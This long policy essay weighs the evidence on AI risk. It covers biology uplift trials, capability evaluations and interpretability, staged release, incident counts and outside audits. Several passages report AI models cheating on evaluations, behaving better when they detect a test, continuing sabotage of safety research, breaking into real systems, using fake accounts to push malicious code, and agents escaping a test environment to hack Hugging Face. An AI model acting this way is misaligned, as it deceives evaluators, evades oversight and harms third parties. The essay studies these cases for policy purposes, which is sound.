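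The experiment may overstate what an attacker could do in some ways and understate it in others. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But the participants were not very good at using AI. Four in ten never showed the models a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. An attacker with months to practise might get more out of the same models.

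### Why novices did better at a computer

Novices gained much more in a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, the people with models also beat experts working without AI.

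Despite the large multiple, people with models still got most answers wrong. The critical blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent. Those rounded rates give a ratio of 3.4, so the published figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The design was also looser than Active Site's. Ten people did the written problems, alternating between working with and without models, and only the coding problems used random assignment. Even so, the lower end of the interval is well above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

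Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. One explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something and can't easily get from text. If so, even perfect advice would give them only limited help. The other explanation is that the advice was bad, a problem that would shrink as models improve.

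Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for the second explanation in the laboratory trial's chat logs and notebooks. They looked at one task that begins with a choice people can make entirely at a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who got that far had requested the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones and then used them, and only 29 made a final attempt with an approach that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent for people who started with a sound approach. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

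This weakens the argument that the need for hands-on skill will protect society however good the models become. It doesn't prove that a new trial would find a large effect, because the people who got the first step right may also have been the most able.

### Results about models already replaced

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and the analysis of why people failed followed in November. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of the people who ran it, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial, and they usually release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it.

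The account blames a shortage of skilled staff more than a shortage of money, since some written tests of biological knowledge cost just as much to develop. It proposes a large trial every six months to check whether quicker tests of the models are still a good guide, but only where a developer can tighten the safeguards after release if a later trial finds a problem. The plan therefore does not suit open-weight models.

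Developers have already assessed models newer than those of 2025. The summary *RSP Evaluations* reports that in an Anthropic trial in April 2026, people using Claude Mythos Preview to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. By September, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (*System Card*, 2026). The company released the general version with safeguards that block such help.

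Anthropic reached that judgement by weighing several kinds of test, and no published experiment has shown novices succeeding with the model where those without it failed. Still, Anthropic considers the danger real enough to restrict access to the model. The best public trial found no significant effect, but it tested Anthropic's models from 2025, so its result does not establish how much the newer model helps novices.

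Researchers can save time by comparing two models instead of comparing a model with the internet. This design can quickly show that a new model is more helpful than an old one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot, unrelated to weapons, in which people had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6.

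A small trial that compares one model with another is a poor way to show that a model is safe. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with an open-weight model in November, describes a trial in which 20 people used either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The difference between the two groups was not significant, and the company concluded that Beam gave no material uplift. But a trial with 20 people could have detected only a very large difference. And if Kimi K3 already helps novices a great deal, a model that helps them just as much would pass.

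### What experts predicted

Governments that can't wait for trials might ask experts instead. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The figure rose to 1.5 per cent assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

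Most of the forecasters surveyed expected that to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that had scheduled its rules around these forecasts would have been more than five years late.

Experts then made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its outcome.

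| Median forecast of success in all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Skilled general forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts had underestimated how soon models would do well on the test and overestimated how much they would help a novice in the lab. A high score on a biology test is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the 2025 forecasts assumed. The later survey supports this. Models had by then met the condition that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5 per cent, but the median forecast was still 0.3 per cent. That forecast came from different people and covered a slightly broader kind of disaster. After learning the trial's result, those who answered again lowered it to 0.2 per cent.

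Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to all such probabilities can be raised against these last figures. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Predictions of a test score or a trial result are more useful, because someone can check them soon afterwards. Parry and colleagues collected some of these too, and the median forecast was that 7 per cent of people with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

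### How far "no significant uplift" supports waiting

A rough calculation shows how much the laboratory trial should change someone's mind. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that the models of 2025 doubled a novice's odds of success and that they made no difference. A trial of this size would fail to find a significant effect 64 per cent of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95 per cent of the time if they made no difference. Learning only that the result was not significant should therefore lower her estimate of the probability that they doubled the odds from 50 per cent to about 40. Because the group with models did slightly worse, the full figures lower it further, to roughly 30 per cent, though the better results in individual tasks would raise it again.

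The trial was better able to detect larger effects, with a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. A legislator who initially thought a tripling as likely as no effect should therefore lower the probability of a tripling from 50 to about 22 per cent on the headline result alone. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virus builders, and that was a sound reason not to ban those models on the ground that they did. Whether they gave novices a modest advantage is "not yet shown", as is almost everything about their successors. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who have less to learn and might get further with the same help.

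Governments can make the next trial more useful by deciding beforehand what result would matter. The METR account mentions a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a finding that would inform policy. A trial needs only about 70 people in each group to detect a gain of that size from a starting success rate of 5 per cent, and Active Site's trial was roughly that large. An if-then commitment could name such a gain as its trigger. But developers would have to build the safeguards before the trial ended, because the filters that block dangerous biological requests can take months to develop.

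## What tests of the models themselves show

Uplift trials take too long to finish before most releases, so developers rely heavily on capability evaluations, which need only the model, a set of tasks and a way to mark the results.

### From a set of tasks to a decision

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such evaluation. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. To test a model, METR connects it to a harness, software that gives the model tools and reports the results of its actions. The testers first use a small practice set to choose a harness and fix technical faults so that the model performs at its best, which researchers call "elicitation". The model then attempts each task in the main set six times, for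 about 1,000 runs in total. The runs could finish in a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because crashes and faulty tasks force restarts and people have to review suspicious successes.

METR summarises the results with a curve of this form:

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its "50% time horizon". If β were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks, but would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about five minutes. Which success rate matters depends on the danger. A criminal using a model to find a flaw in a bank's software needs only one success in many attempts, whereas a hospital that lets a model manage its records needs it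 to be right almost every time.

A developer turns test results into a decision by comparing them with a threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards. It found that none reached "High" in AI self-improvement.

A high score translates into harm only if the score reflects a real ability, the ability helps someone do what they otherwise could not, someone tries, and society's defences fail. An evaluation tests only the first of these conditions, while uplift trials test the second. Models had beaten virologists on a written test well before the laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices.

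The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in use. METR's tasks illustrate one cause. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most real work is messier. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of marking it automatically. A score on tidy tasks can therefore overstate what a model will achieve in an office or laboratory. Other faults in testing make models look weaker or safer than they are.

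### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65 per cent. They judged that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives much less support to claims about other sciences, such as medicine or engineering. It largely fails to support some developers' claim that a model has general graduate-level reasoning, because the test includes no logical puzzles or philosophical arguments and nobody has shown that GPQA scores predict how well a model handles them.

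These verdicts are partly subjective, as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge, but the method also suits tests of whether a model is dangerous. A test can directly measure whether a model answers questions about viruses, but the claim that it could help a novice make a weapon is much broader and needs other evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act already uses benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to help classify models by risk. If those benchmarks miss what matters for safety, officials may trust a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one.

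Even a well-designed task measures the wrong thing if the model cheats. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
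|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the independent test relied partly on the developer's own results.

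*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in tests of hacking ability. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described their conduct as wrong in less than half of cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that how developers train a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and believes that cheating has not inflated those results, but the review takes time, and a more capable model might hide its cheating better.

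### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

A model can also fail because the testers set it up badly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3 per cent on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the same model scored 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated the average human score at 48 per cent.

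The choice of harness mattered even more for a stronger model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5 and 98 per cent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, now publishes both kinds of result. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other is closer to what customers use. For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score is more relevant, because an attacker will use whatever set-up works best.

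OpenAI had good reason to look for the fault, since the low score made its model seem worse than it was. A developer whose model does badly on a test of weapons knowledge has much less reason to look for a fault in the harness. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers can show how hard they tried to raise it.

A different problem, known as saturation, arises when a model solves almost every task and the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, the official score for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 was 7.8 per cent, but by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly full marks with the better harness. ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of general intelligence, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. Once a model gets a perfect score on a test of biological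 knowledge, that test can no longer provide evidence that the model is safe, so developers need a harder one.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its users or sabotage their work, have a further weakness, because a model that detects the test may behave better than it would in use. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recounts that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0 per cent of the time in the company's tests in 2025 because it had detected that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals linked to that detection and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Weakening the signals may have disturbed the model in other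 ways, so the second figure does not reliably predict how often it would misbehave in use, but the first was clearly too reassuring.

AISI has built more realistic tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Later tests placed newer models partway through work in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI says models are increasingly aware of being evaluated, which limits what such results can show.

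A newer model's better score is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0 per cent. The newer model could have improved because it was trained better or because it was better at recognising the test. A few months earlier, METR had written that GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour was partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less of it.

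Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a behaviour never appears in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A behaviour that never appears in 300 runs could therefore still occur in about 1 per cent of uses, or 10,000 times in a million. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, which may not hold if it can recognise when it is being tested.

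A model can make the opposite mistake and treat real events as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three of the cases but missed a set of records that contained the fourth. The company then widened the search to 481 million records. An evaluator who sees a model attack a simulated company cannot easily tell whether it would attack a real one.

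In a separate AISI test, the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of these runs, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

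### What looking inside models adds

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. If they could fully explain a model, regulators would not have to infer its dangers from a sample of its behaviour. Such an explanation was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Nanda and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

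Some researchers are more hopeful about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons (the individual units of a network), even in models with trillions of weights. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model, but he found that 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret in later designs. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, a regulator who knew what each neuron responds to could not predict from that alone what billions of connections between neurons will produce in a new situation.

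For now, interpretability is most useful for checking other tests, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These checks are becoming more necessary because testers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and this written reasoning is becoming less complete. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

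Lindsey also states that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model can therefore pass a test without recognising that it is being tested, and still behave badly in a situation that neither the training nor the test covered.

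If governments needed a complete theory of how AI models work before regulating them, they would have to wait for a science whose leading teams have turned to more immediate problems. But partial understanding can already expose a misleading test result, and governments can use that knowledge in the meantime.

### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 after inconclusive tests, and wrote that it did not know whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, required these safeguards for any model that could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model the company had not yet determined was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard, so it was not treating every new model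 as dangerous.

The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons information. They also included more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. Some of these limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, which makes such a large file harder to steal unnoticed. The classifiers required moderately more computing power and sometimes affected legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

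Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided to develop the safeguards even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

Anthropic had no proof that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, and the later laboratory trial provided none. A rule that required demonstrated danger would therefore have led to a different decision, and the safeguards might not have become compulsory until Anthropic's 2026 judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1.

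The burden of proof can matter more than the test. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous before testing. One rule requires safeguards unless the chance is below 5 per cent, and another requires them only if it is above 95 per cent. The table shows the chance that the model is dangerous after each test result, for a mediocre test and a very good one.

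| Share of dangerous and of harmless models that the test classifies correctly | If the test flags the model | If the test clears the model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 99% | 96% | 0.3% |

With the mediocre test, the first rule always requires safeguards and the second never does, so the result doesn't affect either decision. With the very good test, both rules require safeguards for a flagged model and neither requires them for a cleared one. People who disagree about the burden of proof therefore have a shared interest in better tests. Until those exist, a legislature has to choose between the risk of requiring unnecessary safeguards and the risk of failing to require necessary ones.

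The lower burden is easier to defend for safeguards like those on Opus 4. They were narrow, the company could reverse them, and users kept almost all of the model's benefits, while the harm they guarded against could have been enormous. The same reasoning would not justify banning a model on a 6 per cent chance of danger, because a ban would remove all of the model's benefits.

A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could test less if the law required proof of danger, but would have to test more if the law required evidence of safety. Requiring evidence of safety can also make a temporary precaution permanent, because developers may never be able to rule out a danger as tests saturate. Anthropic also wrote the policy, ran the tests and decided what counted as far enough below the threshold. A less cautious company could interpret similar wording more generously.

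### Tests that could trigger legal duties

A worrying score on an imperfect test could reasonably trigger a report to officials, further testing or narrow safeguards. A prohibition should require stronger evidence, such as several different tests that agree or an uplift trial with a clear result.

Salaudeen and colleagues propose that, before AI is deployed in critical areas such as healthcare, developers should have to state which claims their evaluations support and why the evidence is valid. For tests of dangerous abilities, the statement should also describe the harness, the elicitation effort, how cheating was treated and any signs that the model recognised the test. Testers would also need to measure their error rates, as AISI did for its cheating-detection program by running it on examples that people had already identified. Testers could similarly check an evaluation of dangerous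 skills by including models already known to have those skills.

A legal threshold will also become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a procedure for replacing the measure as well as changing the number. Replacing the measure is essential when a test is saturated, because raising the pass mark from 95 to 99 per cent would not make the tasks any harder.

Developers are best placed to run most tests, because they can test a model throughout its training and have records that outsiders lack. But they also profit from a favourable result. METR had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions and to the model's raw chain of thought, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but cautions that the public should not treat such an evaluation as formal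 oversight. It adds that no ordinary pre-release test can establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

A sensible division of work would leave routine testing to developers and give a public body, or independent testers it approves, the right to repeat the tests, inspect the records and publish the findings. Independent testers are not necessarily competent. AISI's test affected real people, and an outside partner built the tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. After the AISI incident, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start, and Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing tests. Outside testers would also have to meet those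 standards.

Outside evaluators would also need enough time. AISI warns that faster releases may leave them unable to do the checks that a reliable result requires. A law could set a minimum testing period before release. For an evaluation like METR's, this would be at least two weeks, and longer if the testers found cheating.

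## What observation of AI systems in use shows

Testers can only try the situations they think of, so some evidence about an AI system appears only once people are using it. OpenAI planned for this as early as 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages and watched for misuse between releases.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions. It published the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe what OpenAI and its partners learned in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

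OpenAI's staff monitored public forums and saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but found nobody doing it. When the company published the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But in a survey by Cornell University, one of OpenAI's research partners, readers gave the largest model's text an average credibility score of almost 7 out of 10. Researchers at another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detection program recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

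Casado is right that the predicted widespread abuse did not follow. But OpenAI could not see what people did with the weights on their own computers, and competent propagandists had no reason to discuss their work on public forums. Even if OpenAI had found serious misuse in June, it could only have held back the larger versions, not recalled the ones it had already published.

The precedent is weaker now, mainly because models can do much more. GPT-2 could write a plausible news story, whereas the models of 2026 can find flaws in software and carry out an attack, so a few weeks of misuse could do far more damage. Nine months is also a long wait, because at the pace the UN's scientific panel cites, the software tasks that leading systems can complete would become roughly two to five times as long in that time. Even in 2019 OpenAI could not control the timing, because two graduate students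 at Brown University trained their own copy of the largest model with about $50,000 worth of computing and released it in August.

Staged release still makes sense for a closed model. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners first, it could see how they used the model and could have withdrawn it.

### Counting incidents

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from the public, mostly news articles. Its editors decide which submissions qualify and group articles about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search the world's news and classify what it finds.

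The AI Incident Database also counts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD reserves the word "incident" for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". If a self-driving car narrowly misses a cyclist, the database can record an incident and the OECD a hazard. A legislator who compares the two counts may mistake this difference in definition for a change in how often such events occur.

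Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up 56 per cent from 149 in 2023. But people were also using AI more. ChatGPT alone grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. If its growth was typical, the number of recorded incidents per user fell by almost half. The database's editors may also have found more incidents because journalists were writing more about AI. Without a denominator, such as the number of users or conversations, the count can't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous.

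The true number of incidents is much higher than 233. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program made the decision, and a company that loses money to a voice-cloning scam may prefer to keep quiet. Newsworthy events are also more likely to reach the database than common ones. Incident databases can therefore show that a kind of harm exists and how it happens, but they are a poor measure of how often it occurs.

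### What developers can see

The developer of a closed model has much better data, because every request passes through its computers. Automated filters flag suspicious accounts, investigators read some of the records, and the company bans the users it catches. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the hackers broke into a few of their targets.

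Such reports are strong evidence that people misuse AI in these ways. They are much weaker evidence of how common the misuse is, since they contain only the cases that a company detected and chose to publish. A rise from one year to the next could reflect more misuse or better detection. The companies also can't monitor people who run open-weight models on their own machines, so the figures exclude any misuse that moves to those models.

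Usage studies sample from all conversations instead of only the suspicious ones. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic without any researcher reading them. By June 2025, 73 per cent of messages on consumer accounts were unrelated to work. Only 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection, which was less than many people had assumed. The researchers excluded people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. They also excluded users who said they were under 18, so the study does not show how AI affects teenagers.

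In October 2025 OpenAI published a rarer kind of evidence, an estimate of the share of users showing signs of possible harm. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had over 800 million weekly users, so this meant more than a million people. At that scale, ChatGPT's answers to people in crisis matter a great deal. But the estimate doesn't establish whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, because about 5 per cent of American adults seriously consider suicide in any year and many of them would naturally be among its users. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and do not use ChatGPT, or people who received different versions of it.

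Outsiders usually cannot get the data for such comparisons. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers on 100 kinds of information they might publish. In December 2025 the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Among the topics developers disclosed least about were how people use their models and what effects the models have, which is the information a regulator would most need from them after release.

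The index measures disclosure only. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* explains that a developer earns one point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and describing how a website can refuse it. A developer could earn that point even if few website owners manage to use the procedure. Outsiders still have to examine what a high-scoring developer discloses.

### Bing Chat and the limits of public complaints

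Within days of Microsoft launching Bing Chat in February 2023, users had found that it could give hostile replies and had posted the conversations online. In this respect observation worked well, because it exposed a fault that Microsoft had either missed or failed to fix before the launch.

Microsoft wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and it soon limited users to five questions at a time. But it never published a report on the causes, and Casper and colleagues think this is simply because a report would not have helped its public relations. Users could see that the chatbot threatened people, but not which tests the company had run or what the results were. That information would have helped another developer avoid the same mistake.

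### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI was much more open about a more serious event. In July 2026 it revealed that a large group of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face to look for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

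About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

According to ABC News, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It has not publicly described what they did. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

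Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models easy to monitor, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says the company's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

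The Wall Street Journal later reported that some of the three researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, which OpenAI considered an unapproved app, to talk to an outside safety researcher, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). This does not clearly favour either side, and OpenAI said it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

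Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute on this evidence. Contact with METR can't be the whole explanation, since Wang's account of her own dismissal does not involve it. OpenAI may also have had a legitimate reason to control what its staff told outsiders, because details of how it monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. But it has not published the facts needed to check whether it applied its policies fairly. Researchers still at OpenAI may not know which conversations with an evaluator could lead to dismissal, and the safest response is to say less. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups, which would be useful whichever account is true.

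They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to stop working with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of four outside organisations whose staff will assess its safety work from inside the company. The access may be narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

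Outside evaluators also depend on the company's permission to publish. METR's (2025) review of how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss first mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. METR removed the reference at the request of OpenAI, which treats such drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence about how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice.

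### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A security scare in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret events as they happen. About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several bugs in the language in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers saw no way to exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, turned the bugs into working attacks and warned the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

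On 21 October, the foundation released emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the flaws one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did. Many people feared that criminals, who also have AI, would take over huge numbers of websites before the owners could install the patches.

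Attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, days before patches were released, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japan's banks had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said no attempt had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

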